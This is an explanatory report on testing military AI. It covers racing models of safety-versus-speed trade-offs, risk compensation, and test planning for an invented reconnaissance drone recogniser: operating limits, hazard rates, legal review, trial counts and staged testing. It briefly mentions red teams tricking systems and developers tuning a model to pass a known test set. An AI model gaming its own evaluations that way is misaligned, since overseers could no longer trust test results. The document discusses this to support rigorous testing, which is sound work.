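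Submarine warfare shows how a rule can fail when following it is too dangerous. Under the law of naval warfare before the First World War, attackers were expected to provide for the safety of a merchant ship's crew. A submarine could not do this without surfacing, which exposed it to attack. The rule gave way to unrestricted submarine warfare, and CNAS treats the case as a warning for rules on autonomous weapons.

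Being first to deploy most kinds of military AI probably brings only a modest advantage. Horowitz and Scharre thought in 2021 that armed forces were adopting AI much as they had adopted computers, without a fervent arms race. A better maintenance planner or image recogniser is useful, but a rival that gets one a year later would not lose a war because of the delay. The temptation to rush is greater for a system that might find and destroy an adversary's nuclear forces before the adversary could retaliate, which Qi calls both a possibility and a temptation. States may therefore be least likely to follow a testing norm for the systems that could cause the worst accidents.

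### What the racing models add

In the two-state game, testing is all or nothing and both sides know all the payoffs. Three published models relax these assumptions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adapts that model to states competing over a dangerous military technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, lets states wait and learn before they deploy anything.

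| | Armstrong and colleagues | Emery-Xu and colleagues | Stafford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors | Any number of teams | Two states | Two states |
| Their choice | A level of safety from 0 to 1 | A level of safety from 0 to 1 | Each period, wait or deploy a more or less capable version |
| Who wins | Always the highest score, capability minus safety | Probably the higher score | The more capable version gets the first chance |
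| Who can cause a disaster | Only the winner | Only the winner, or both in an extension | Either state |
| What they know | Nothing, their own capability, or everyone's | The same three settings | How much each side has learned |

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. Teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ. When μ is 1, a team that gives up every precaution gains as much as the gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams. When μ is large, capability matters more than skipping precautions.

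When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that slightly lowers its safety level s improves its chance of winning, which is worth se/μ per unit of safety given up, where e is the enmity between teams. It also adds risk in the races it would have won anyway, which are one in n if there are n teams. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the added risk, at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, safety settles at one half and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, the chance is 80 per cent. If the two teams halve their enmity, they choose full safety and the risk disappears.

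Giving teams more information can raise the risk of disaster. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give no risk if they know neither team's capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. A team that learns it is weak cuts corners on safety to compensate, and two teams that learn they are close both cut corners to try to stay in front. At lower enmity and a low μ, however, it can be safer for each team to know both capabilities than only its own.

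Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the race. Their parameter m, which they call decisiveness, determines how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance when m is 1 and a 73 per cent chance when m is 10. States cut safety more when a small lead is likely to win, so more decisive races are usually more dangerous. In one simulation, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous above that. Public knowledge mostly reassures states or persuades those behind to give up when luck matters, but it shows close rivals that they can gain by cutting safety when a small lead is likely to win.

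The missile race of the late 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted of mass-producing missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when Washington learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. The case shows that a state can build up its weapons because it wrongly believes it is behind. It is weaker evidence about safety, because building more missiles is different from skipping their tests.

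These results are a reason for negotiators of a testing agreement to treat the disclosure of methods and scores separately. A state can publish how it tests while revealing little about how good its weapons are, but publishing the scores may show a close rival how little it would need to improve to overtake that state.

The basic models assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. In practice, rival armed forces both field their systems and either can have an accident, so military AI better fits a variant in which Emery-Xu and colleagues split responsibility for safety equally between winner and loser. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own precautions and takes fewer of them. When states know nothing about capabilities and enmity is 0.9, the formula implies that safety effort can fall by up to 45 per cent.

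The models disagree about which races are most dangerous. When capabilities are public, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman find the greatest danger between close rivals, because a small cut in safety can change the winner. Stafford and colleagues find that a close race can be safer than one with a leader and a laggard, if enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable. In their model, states can wait and learn, so a state that has caught up can be somewhat patient, while one that is slightly behind may have to gamble before the leader finishes. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support for the worry about laggards. Participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. They were playing a simplified game, so the result is better evidence of how competition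 affects individuals than of how a defence ministry decides.

In all three models a disaster hits every competitor, and in Armstrong's and Emery-Xu's models it also wipes out the value of winning. Most accidents with military AI would do neither. The models are useful for showing whether enmity, secrecy and decisiveness push states toward testing or rushing, but their percentages are not forecasts. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect little corner-cutting over a next-generation tank or fighter aircraft, even between bitter rivals, because losing such a race does a state relatively little harm.

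### When better safety knowledge fails to reduce risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* shows when learning how to make a weapon safer might not reduce accidents. Safety improvements make each use less dangerous, but they can also lead states to use a version of the technology that they had been avoiding. This second effect, called risk compensation, can outweigh the first.

In one simulation, Stafford and colleagues set enmity at 0.3 and start with one state ahead. Deploying a version that a state understands well carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster. They then vary the risk of deploying the most capable version the state can build. If that risk is above about 20 per cent, both states can settle into holding back, and deploy only a less capable version once the laggard has caught up. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard still waits but the leader no longer does. Below about 17 per cent,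 both deploy their most capable version at every stage. Reducing this risk from 21 to 16 per cent can therefore raise the chance that the race ends in disaster. If engineers reduce the risk much further, the chance of disaster falls again, because both states are already deploying the most capable versions they can.

In this model, a safety improvement is more likely to make rivals safer when they are highly hostile. Such states are more willing to deploy the riskiest versions anyway, whereas less hostile states hold back from them, and a modest improvement can remove their reason for restraint. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which describes a related model, similarly suggests that risk compensation is weaker among companies already close to the limit of what they can build. The exact thresholds, including the 17 per cent figure, come from one set of assumptions in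 a preliminary paper and are not a sound basis for planning a weapons programme. In practice, a small safety gain needs more scrutiny than a large one.

Other modellers leave this effect out. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that safety knowledge directly lowers the hazard at every level of capability, so a year of safety research cuts it to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. That may be reasonable if something else limits how developers use their systems. If nothing does, the paper assumes an answer to the question Stafford and colleagues study.

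The same problem can occur within a single army. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a drone has two accidents per 1,000 flights and flies 1,000 times a year. Testing halves the accident rate, which makes commanders confident enough to fly the drone 3,000 times a year. Annual accidents rise from two to three. The army may still be better off because of what the extra flights achieve, but a neighbour whose border the drone crosses by mistake suffers the extra accident without any of the benefit. Testing therefore has to come with limits on where and how units may use the system, and commanders have to keep to those limits even after good test results.

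### Accepting risk in war

Armed forces accept risks that a civilian company would not, including deaths in training accidents. They are often right to, because a weapon that arrives late can lead to more deaths than one that sometimes fails. In the two-state game, war raises both b and L. It may also lower s, because an accident cannot start a war that is already under way, although it can still draw in other countries. If s falls to zero, c + s falls from 4 to 2, and both sides then rush even when b and L are only 3.

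This is a strong objection to any norm that demands the same testing in war as in peace, but a weaker one to testing in general. Fielding a weapon early brings no benefit if it doesn't work, and leaders under pressure tend to assume that it will. During the Second World War, Germany diverted money from proven weapons into jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, and CNAS notes that none of them matured until after the war. A government also needs to know how large a risk is before it can decide sensibly whether to take it. The best time to find out is before a war, when extra testing causes some delay but few lives depend on when the weapon is fielded. Some governments treat delay as a serious risk even in peacetime, and the later discussion of fielding decisions covers their policies.

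### Welcoming a rival's unreliable weapons

A state might reasonably want its enemy's targeting software to miss. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that helping another state to test properly may make that state's weapons more effective. The helper therefore has to judge whether a reliable enemy weapon is more dangerous than an unreliable one.

Whether a state gains from a rival's testing depends on whom the rival's failures would harm. If a rival's logistics software sends fuel to the wrong depot, only the rival suffers, and other states have no reason to help. But a false alarm from its early-warning system may lead it to attack another state. Failures of armed autonomous boats in disputed waters could also harm other states. States therefore have much more reason to want their rivals' systems to be reliable in these areas than in logistics, and Cold War exchanges on nuclear safety rested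 on similar reasoning. An agreement limited to systems whose failures could harm other states would depend less on each side's generosity than one that covered all military AI.

A state that hopes a rival's weapon will fail also assumes that the rival knows the weapon is poor. A government that wrongly trusts an untested weapon may start a war it would otherwise have avoided, and the other side would have to fight that war even if it won.

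### Using the fear of accidents

Some leaders may find the fear of accidents useful, because a rival that believes a crisis could slip out of control may back down first. An extreme example is the "dead hand", a system that would launch nuclear retaliation automatically if an attack killed the country's leaders. The Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automated version called Perimeter. CNAS concedes that such systems have some logic, since a government that is sure it can retaliate has less reason to launch on an ambiguous warning. A leader who wants rivals to fear accidents has no wish to reassure them, so the shared-interest argument will not persuade him to be open about his tests.

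A leader who negotiates by seeming reckless may still want the tests. A threat of automatic retaliation is useful only if the system does not launch when nobody attacks, since a false launch would destroy the country that the threat was meant to protect. He therefore needs to know what sets off his own weapon. But he has reason to resist transparency, because a rival that knows the system is reliable and under control has less to fear from a crisis. Such leaders could therefore find it easier to accept a norm that asks states to test than one that also asks them to reveal the results.

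### Losses that fall on civilians

In the game, c and s include only the losses a government counts as its own. The people aboard Iran Air Flight 655 were foreign civilians who had no say in how the US Navy tested its displays or trained its crews. A government can test as much as its own interest requires and still expose foreign civilians to a risk it would not accept for its own forces.

This gap can determine whether a government tests or rushes. In the prisoner's dilemma with b and L both 6, suppose an accident's expected cost is 2 to the government and another 3 to civilians, whose losses it ignores. Then c + s is 4, less than 6, so the government rushes. If it counted the civilian losses, c would be 5 and c + s would be 7, so it would test whatever its rival did. Domestic politics may affect how much of the harm a government counts. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies mind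 disasters more than autocracies do, and find that races become safer as the average cost of a disaster to the competing states rises. They also find that a democracy takes fewer precautions against an autocratic rival than against another democracy.

This objection shows that shared interest between governments is too narrow a basis for a testing norm. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* argues instead that governments have a moral duty to test, because untested weapons raise the risk of harm to innocent people. That duty holds even when a government would gain from rushing. Legal weapons reviews, public inquiries and compensation for victims can give the duty some practical force, because they make a government bear some of the consequences that it could otherwise ignore.

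## Setting operating limits, failure rates and the number of trials

A government that accepts a duty to test its weapons still has to decide how much testing is enough. That depends on where it plans to use a system, what the system's failures could cause and how rare those failures must be. Planners have to settle these questions before the first trial, because they cannot judge whether a system has passed until they have set the highest failure rate they will accept.

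### The example system and its operating limits

The example from here on is an invented system, and all its figures are illustrative. An army flies a small patrol drone over a contested rural district. Its camera sends live video to an operator on the ground, and recognition software (the recogniser) draws a box around each vehicle that it classes as military. The operator looks at the marked vehicle and decides whether to report it to a headquarters, which may order an artillery strike. Although the drone is unarmed, a box around a farmer's lorry could lead to a strike on the farmer.

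No system is dependable under all conditions, as the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) points out, so a useful claim of dependability must state what it covers. The drone's operating limits might read as follows.

| | Within the limits | Outside the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Marking vehicles for one trained operator, who checks each mark | Sending marks straight to a weapon; marking people |
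| Place | Farmland and villages, seen from 300 to 800 metres up | Towns, forest, snow |
| Weather and light | Sunrise to sunset, visibility of at least 5 km, no rain | Night, fog, blowing dust |
| Targets | Twelve listed types of tank, armoured carrier, gun and army truck | Pickup trucks and other civilian models that fighters may use |
| Enemy actions | Parking beside buildings, ordinary camouflage nets | Decoys, patterns painted to fool the software, interference with the video |

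A crew has to be able to tell when it has crossed a limit, so the limit should be something it can check, such as whether a landmark 5 km away is visible, rather than "good weather". The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the US manual for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires testers to define the full range of conditions in which a system will operate and to collect evidence across it. They must also assess whether users can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves its expected conditions. The manual concentrates on software like the recogniser, which learns from labelled examples, and excludes generative AI, whose behaviour is much harder to bound in advance.

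Narrow limits make testing cheaper but the drone less useful. In a northern winter, a daylight-only drone stays on the ground for two thirds of the day, and a commander who expects an attack at night will be tempted to fly it anyway. The programme office should therefore write the limits together with the units that will fly the drone.

### Grading hazards and setting tolerable rates

American programmes take their method for this step from the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard also known as MIL-STD-882E. Engineers identify each hazard, judge how severe its consequences could be and how likely they are, and remove the hazard or reduce the risk. The four severity grades are catastrophic (which includes any death), critical, marginal and negligible. For the drone, the result might look like this.

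| Hazard | What could follow | Severity | Tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser marks a civilian vehicle | A strike kills civilians | Catastrophic | 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles |
| Recogniser marks one of the army's own vehicles | A strike kills the army's own soldiers | Catastrophic | None set: the display must show friendly units |
| Recogniser misses an enemy vehicle | A patrol drives into an ambush | Catastrophic | 1 in 20 military vehicles |
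| No warning when the drone flies into fog | The operator relies on worthless marks | Catastrophic | 1 in 100 flights into fog |
| Computer overheats and the drone comes down | Someone on the ground suffers a lasting injury | Critical | 1 in 1,000 flights |
| Recogniser freezes | The operator searches by eye until it restarts | Negligible | 1 in 50 flights |

The acceptable rate of a failure depends on more than its severity. A missed enemy vehicle and a civilian vehicle marked as military can both lead to deaths, but the table allows fifty times as many misses. A miss leaves a patrol about as exposed as it would have been without the drone, provided the patrol still keeps its own lookout, while a false mark creates a new danger. As with Patriot, the requirements need to include both rates, because a more cautious recogniser makes fewer false marks but misses more enemy vehicles. A better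 recogniser would not protect the army's own vehicles, because it would correctly mark an army truck as a military vehicle. Protecting them requires a display that shows where friendly units are.

Engineers find a tolerable failure rate by working backwards from the harm. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that the requirement for a computer comes from an analysis of the larger system around it. Suppose the drone's camera passes over 100,000 civilian vehicles a year and the recogniser wrongly marks 1 in 1,000 of them, or 100 vehicles. If the operator wrongly confirms 1 in 20 of those marks, and headquarters fails to stop 1 in 10 of the resulting reports, the army strikes a civilian vehicle about once every two years. If tired operators confirm half the marks, the army strikes five civilian vehicles a year.

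This multiplication assumes that the checks catch errors independently. But a lorry that looks like an army truck to the software probably looks like one to the operator too, and to a headquarters watching the same video. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem in programs that separate teams write for the same task. An input that one version fails on is probably hard, so the other versions are more likely to fail on it too.

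An accountable official should decide whether one such strike every two years is tolerable. The Department of Defense standard defines acceptable risk as whatever the responsible authority is willing to accept without further mitigation, and ready-made thresholds can't replace that decision. According to slides from a 2005 conference of the NDIA, an American defence industry association, the figures in the standard came from a committee. Its threshold for an "improbable" event, one in a million, came from the munitions field and had seemed impossible to approach. The slides also show that the figures in one edition applied to a single item, while the previous edition left this unspecified. The difference is large, because a failure that one drone has once in a century will happen about five times a year in a fleet of 500.

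### What a legal weapons review asks of the tests

A legal weapons review of the drone mainly concerns distinction, the rule that attackers must tell fighters from civilians and military objects from civilian ones. Callahan suggests that reviewers ask whether tests can prove that an AI system performs a specific task lawfully in a specific context, instead of asking whether the system is trustworthy.

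The reviewer first has to separate legal protection from vehicle type, which is all the recogniser detects. The law protects an army ambulance even though it is a military vehicle, and it allows an opponent to attack a civilian model of pickup truck that is carrying fighters and a machine gun. The review should therefore list the protected kinds of vehicle in the district, such as buses, tractors, farm lorries and ambulances, and ask for a false-mark rate for each, because an average over all of them can hide a high rate for one kind. If a test includes 3,000 civilian vehicles but only 20 ambulances, and the recogniser marks none of the 20, the test shows only that it marks fewer than about 14 per cent of ambulances.

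In this district, the ambiguous cases that Callahan wants tested would include green lorries, trailers carrying pipes that look like gun barrels, and ambulances with mud over their markings. He also wants red teams to try to trick a system into breaking the rules. Testers should report these results separately, because error rates on the hardest vehicles overstate the rate in ordinary traffic.

The law sets no acceptable error rate, but it requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. A reviewer can apply that requirement by comparing crews using the recogniser with crews watching the plain video. If the crews using the recogniser report more civilian vehicles as military, the army will struggle to defend its use. The reviewer can also attach conditions, such as requiring headquarters to have a second source before it orders a strike. If fighters in the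 district switch to pickup trucks, the drone is outside its operating limits and the reviewer has to reassess it.

Proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain, is harder to measure. The recogniser does not assess harm. For software that recommends strikes, Callahan proposes using simulated scenarios to test whether it offers less harmful options, such as a smaller munition. Such a test can reveal a tendency, but a commander must still judge how much harm is excessive in a particular case.

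### How many failure-free trials

Testers first have to decide what counts as one trial. A vehicle that stays in view for 20 seconds may appear in 600 video frames, but a recogniser that gets it wrong in one frame will probably get it wrong in the next, so the vehicle counts as one trial. Other systems need other units, such as failures per hour for software that controls something continuously, or failures per demand for an emergency system that rarely has to act.

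Suppose the recogniser fails on each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p and passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from the same formula. Testers choose a confidence level C, often 95 per cent, and want a system as bad as p to have no more than a 1 − C chance of slipping through:

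(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C, which gives n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1 per cent and C = 95 per cent, the right-hand side is −2.996 / −0.01005, or 298.1, so the test needs 299 trials without a failure. At 95 per cent confidence, the number of trials needed is roughly 3 divided by p.

| Failure rate to rule out | No failures, 95% confidence | One failure, 95% confidence | No failures, 99% confidence |
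|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 4,603 |

To meet its requirements, the drone must therefore be tested on 2,995 civilian vehicles without falsely marking any, but on only 59 military vehicles without missing any. In traffic where 1 vehicle in 100 is military, a test with 2,995 civilian vehicles would include about 30 military ones, so the testers have to bring in more military vehicles.

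The 95 per cent describes the test, not the recogniser, and means that a recogniser with a true failure rate of 1 per cent would fail the 299-trial test 95 times in 100. A recogniser with a true rate of 0.1 per cent, ten times better than required, still has about a 26 per cent chance of failing the test, because one failure in 299 trials is enough. Allowing one failure in 473 trials reduces the chance of rejecting this recogniser to about 8 per cent and gives the same protection against a bad one.

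Testers have to choose between the two plans in advance. If they plan 299 trials, see one failure and then carry on to 473, the overall chance of passing for a recogniser with a true failure rate of 1 per cent rises from 5 to about 7.6 per cent. Testing several models and keeping the one that passes is worse. If five models all fail 1 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one passes 299 trials is about 22 per cent.

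If the developers retrain the recogniser after a failure, the count of successes starts again from zero, since the earlier ones came from a different model. Littlewood and Strigini likewise argue that repairing ordinary software can introduce a new fault, and they see no way to gain confidence in the repaired program except to run it for a long time without a failure. The new trials also need new vehicles. The Department of Defense manual requires an independent test set that shares no examples with the training data and that the developers never see, because developers who know the test can tune a model to pass it.

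### When 300 trials count as 81

The formula assumes independent trials, but trials in field tests are rarely independent. Suppose the testers film 300 vehicles at 30 sites, 10 at each. Vehicles at the same site share soil, light and camera angle, so a recogniser that gets one wrong is more likely to get the others there wrong. Statisticians measure this as a correlation within the site, which is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if all ten always come out the same.

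A standard correction from survey sampling divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trials at each site and r is the correlation between their results. With m = 10 and r = 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, and the 300 trials count as about 81. If none of them fails, the test shows only that the failure rate is below about 3.6 per cent, although the testers thought they had shown it was below 1 per cent.

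Filming more vehicles at the same sites barely helps. With 100 vehicles at each of the 30 sites, the 3,000 trials count as only about 98 independent trials. More filming cannot raise that number above 100 (30 divided by 0.3), so the army could not demonstrate a 1 per cent rate at these sites. It would need about 111 sites with 10 vehicles each, or 299 sites with one. A test planner should therefore pay to move the drone to new sites before paying for more hours in the air.

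The correction is approximate when failures are rare. A test without failures cannot show whether failures cluster, so the planner has to get r from other data. The best source is usually the failures from developmental testing.

### Trials inside the limits say nothing about conditions outside them

Trials in clear weather cannot show how the recogniser performs in dust, however many are run. Suppose it never fails within its operating limits but fails on half the vehicles viewed through blowing dust. If crews fly in dust often enough that 1 vehicle in 20 is viewed through it, the overall failure rate is 2.5 per cent, even though trials in clear air would record no failures.

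Mechanical engineers can often extrapolate from heavy loads to lighter ones, since a bridge that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 20. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software usually doesn't allow this, because it fails on particular combinations of events rather than under too much of some identifiable stress. They conclude that nobody can test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. For example, an image recogniser that works in poor light may still fail in bright sun that casts hard shadows.

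The same problem can arise within the operating limits if testers film mostly in open fields but crews fly mostly over villages. Testers should sample places and times in roughly the proportions that units will meet, or calculate a failure rate for each condition and weight the rates by those proportions.

Some trials outside the limits are still worthwhile, because they show how the recogniser fails and whether its fog warning works. Testers can run many of these trials in simulation if it resembles the real conditions closely enough.

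### Rare targets and false alerts

Most of a recogniser's alerts can be wrong even if it correctly identifies 95 per cent of military vehicles and 95 per cent of civilian ones. If 10,000 vehicles pass the camera and 1 in 100 is military, it would be expected to flag 95 military vehicles correctly and 495 civilian vehicles wrongly.

| | Marked | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 95 | 5 | 100 |
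| Civilian | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The operator sees 590 boxes, of which 495, or about 84 per cent, are around civilian vehicles. On a test range where half the vehicles are military, only 5 per cent of the same recogniser's boxes would be wrong. An army that quotes the test-range figure without stating the mix of vehicles is therefore misleading its own crews.

The Department of Defense manual calls for three measures that help show this. Accuracy, the share of all classifications that are correct, is 95 per cent in this example. Recall, the share of military vehicles that the recogniser marks, is also 95 per cent. Precision, the share of marks that are correct, is only 16 per cent. Accuracy is the least useful of the three when targets are rare, since a recogniser that never marked anything would be 99 per cent accurate.

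If the recogniser met the requirement of one false mark per 1,000 civilian vehicles, it would mark about 10 civilian vehicles along with the 95 military ones, and about 9 per cent of its marks would be wrong. The rarity of military vehicles is therefore a reason to set a much stricter limit on false marks than on misses. Rarity also affects the operator, who may stop checking carefully if almost every mark is right, or ignore the marks if almost all are wrong.

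### Choosing which conditions to combine

A recogniser may cope with low sun and with camouflage nets separately but fail when both occur together. Three conditions with two values each give eight combinations to test, but ten give 1,024, which is more than the testers will have time for. Combinatorial testing selects a smaller set of runs that still includes every combination of values for any chosen number of conditions, most simply two. For three conditions, four runs are enough to cover every pair of values. The last column gives invented results for 100 military vehicles in each run.

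| Run | Sun | Background | Vehicle | Misses per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Field | Bare | 2 |
| 2 | High | Village | Netted | 6 |
| 3 | Low | Field | Netted | 14 |
| 4 | Low | Village | Bare | 4 |

Every pair of values, such as low sun with nets or village with bare vehicles, appears in exactly one run. The tests therefore have a chance of revealing a fault that needs only two conditions, but they would miss one that needs low sun, a village and a net together, because no run combines all three. The reduction in runs grows quickly with more conditions. Six runs can cover every pair of values among ten conditions that each have two values.

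The four runs also form a small designed experiment, in which testers vary several conditions together and compare averages. The recogniser misses an average of 10 in 100 netted vehicles and 3 in 100 bare ones. It misses 9 in 100 under low sun and 4 in 100 under high sun, so nets and low sun both appear to raise the miss rate.

Fields also had more misses than villages, 8 in 100 against 5, but the background may not be the cause. Low sun and nets occurred together only in run 3, which took place in a field. If that combination is unusually hard, it would raise the miss rate for fields even if the background has no effect. The testers would have to run the other four combinations to find out. A shortened design always gives up some information of this kind, and the test plan should state which effects the design cannot separate.

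A test needs some trials chosen to cover combinations of conditions and others that measure the failure rate. Four well-chosen runs can reveal a bad combination, but showing that failures are rarer than 1 in 1,000 takes a much larger sample, such as 3,000 vehicles from ordinary traffic, which may include no netted vehicle under low sun. The Department of Defense manual suggests checking whether the test data include the combinations that occur in the operating environment. Even then, testers can only combine conditions they thought of. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes comprehensive testing as no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can change the output.

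### Failure rates too low to test

A few thousand trials can show that the drone meets its strictest requirement, but other systems need failure rates too low for any test to show. If a government would tolerate one false warning of nuclear attack per century, testers would have to run the warning system for about 300 years without a false alarm to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it meets that limit.

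Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, made the classic version of this argument in 1993. Aircraft makers often aim for a chance of catastrophic failure of about one in a billion on a ten-hour flight, which means an average of some 10 billion hours between failures. Testers running one copy of such a system would wait more than 1.1 million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years. A strict target makes sense because even rare failures add up across a fleet. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a rate of one failure per billion hours gives about a 10 per cent chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

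Finding and fixing faults improves reliability more and more slowly, because the common faults appear first and the rare ones take ever longer to find. In data that Littlewood and Strigini give for a command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Extrapolating from another program's record, Butler and Finelli estimate that testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last fault that must be fixed for that program to meet the aircraft target.

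Running several versions of a program and taking a vote helps less than it would if the versions failed independently. If three versions failed independently, each once in a million runs, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when researchers had 27 versions of one program written and gave them a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli point out that testers also can't confirm independence for very reliable systems, because the joint failures they would need to observe are too rare.

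Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by considering how a test should change someone's beliefs. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it only an even chance of running another 1,000. A 1,000-hour test can justify a claim of a million hours only for someone who already believed that claim before the test.

There are exceptions. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives only one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, testing to the one-in-a-billion target takes about 16 months instead of a million years. Ashmore, at a British defence laboratory, likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Recognisers are promising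 candidates for such measurement because a computer can work through stored images far faster than a drone can collect them.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing has made very large simulated tests possible, but ask whether the test equipment and the means of deciding which answers are right can be trusted. For the drone, whoever labelled the images decides which answers are right. If the labels are wrong for 1 vehicle in 200, a test cannot confirm a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, however many images it uses. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can prove, although others often credit them with one. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its owner can afford to collect.

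### What engineers use when testing cannot prove enough

The drone's failure rates can be measured, so a certificate of good practice should not replace its trials. Some engineers conclude from the points above that failure rates for software are pointless, and that a regulator should instead check whether the developer followed good practice. Civil aviation took roughly this course. Littlewood and Strigini object that there is little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices reduce failures, so a developer can follow them all and still not know how safe the product is. Ashmore adds that where measurement is possible, as it is for the drone, a developer who merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

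When the required failure rate is very low, a better answer is to demand less of the complex software. Littlewood and Strigini report that British guidelines for nuclear plants never let designers assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further safety has to come from separate equipment. On the drone, a small separate program could hide all the boxes whenever the height or visibility is outside the operating limits. It would have only a few inputs, so testers could check it far more thoroughly than the recogniser, and engineers might be able to prove mathematically that its logic is correct. But a proof covers only a description of the program and its surroundings, so it could not show that the visibility sensor still works with dust on its lens.

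Engineers also build trust in machines by changing a proven design a little at a time. This works less well for a recogniser, because retraining it does not limit the change to one part.

The army can instead start with less at stake. For the first year, headquarters might treat the drone's reports only as a reason to look again with another sensor, while crews record whether each box was right. The army would relax that rule only when the record was long enough to support a lower failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some systems could enter service under less demanding requirements, as long as the decision is openly about how much risk is acceptable. A nuclear warning system can build such a record only if people check its alarms against other evidence before they act.

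## Testing data, models and whole systems up to live trials

Testers of a military drone start with the images its recogniser learned from and add one layer at a time: the trained model, the drone's computer and radio link, simulated flights and then real ones. If they went straight to field trials, they would find out whether the drone was good enough, but they would struggle to tell why it failed, and every answer would take a day of flying.

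Two US Department of Defense guidebooks from 2025 describe this work. The first, published in February, is for teams testing any system that contains AI. It is most useful on data and trained models, and leaves generative AI to later editions. The second, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, published in September, covers machines that act physically on their own. It excludes decision aids, so it would apply to an autopilot that flew the drone but not to the recogniser. Its advice on simulation and hazard analysis is useful for both. The drone's results and pass criteria below are again illustrative.

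| Stage | Question | Method | Pass criterion | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Do the images suit the task? | Trace, relabel and count them | Correct labels, no gaps, no site in both training and test sets | The test set contains near-copies of training images |
| Model | Does the recogniser work on new images? | Score it on held-out images, changing one condition at a time | It meets both failure rates in every condition | A good average hides a bad condition |
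| Integration | Does it still work inside the drone? | Replay the same images through the drone's hardware and link | Same marks, in the right place, on time | The workshop is cool and the link is perfect |
| Simulation | Can simulated flights replace live ones? | Compare matched runs | Results agree in that condition | Testers extend agreement in easy conditions to hard ones |
| Live trials | Does the drone work where units will fly it? | Fly over real vehicles at new sites | It meets both failure rates within its operating limits | Staged traffic, good weather and expert crews |
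| Enemy action | What can an enemy make it do? | Let a red team attack it | The crew can tell when to stop relying on it | People take a failed attack as proof of safety |

### Checking the data

Every set of images should come with a data card, a short record that the Department of Defense's February guidebook recommends. The card gives the data's source, the date and purpose of collection, what the labels mean, how the developers altered the data and any known problems. A tester might learn from the drone's card that a camera team filmed all the military vehicles on a gravel range and all the civilian ones in villages. A recogniser could then score well by identifying the background instead of the vehicle.

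The guidebook applies verification and validation to data as well as to systems. Verifying data means checking that they are correct and fit for training a model, and validating them means checking that they suit the mission. A set of correctly labelled images of parked tanks would pass verification but fail validation if the model also had to recognise moving tanks.

To check the labels, two people can relabel a random sample without seeing the original labels or the recogniser's answers, and a third person can settle their disagreements. A note from someone who saw the vehicle from the roadside is even better evidence. Testers often recheck only the images that the recogniser seems to have got wrong. This corrects cases where a wrong label made a right answer look wrong, but misses those where a wrong label matched a wrong answer, so it can only raise the score.

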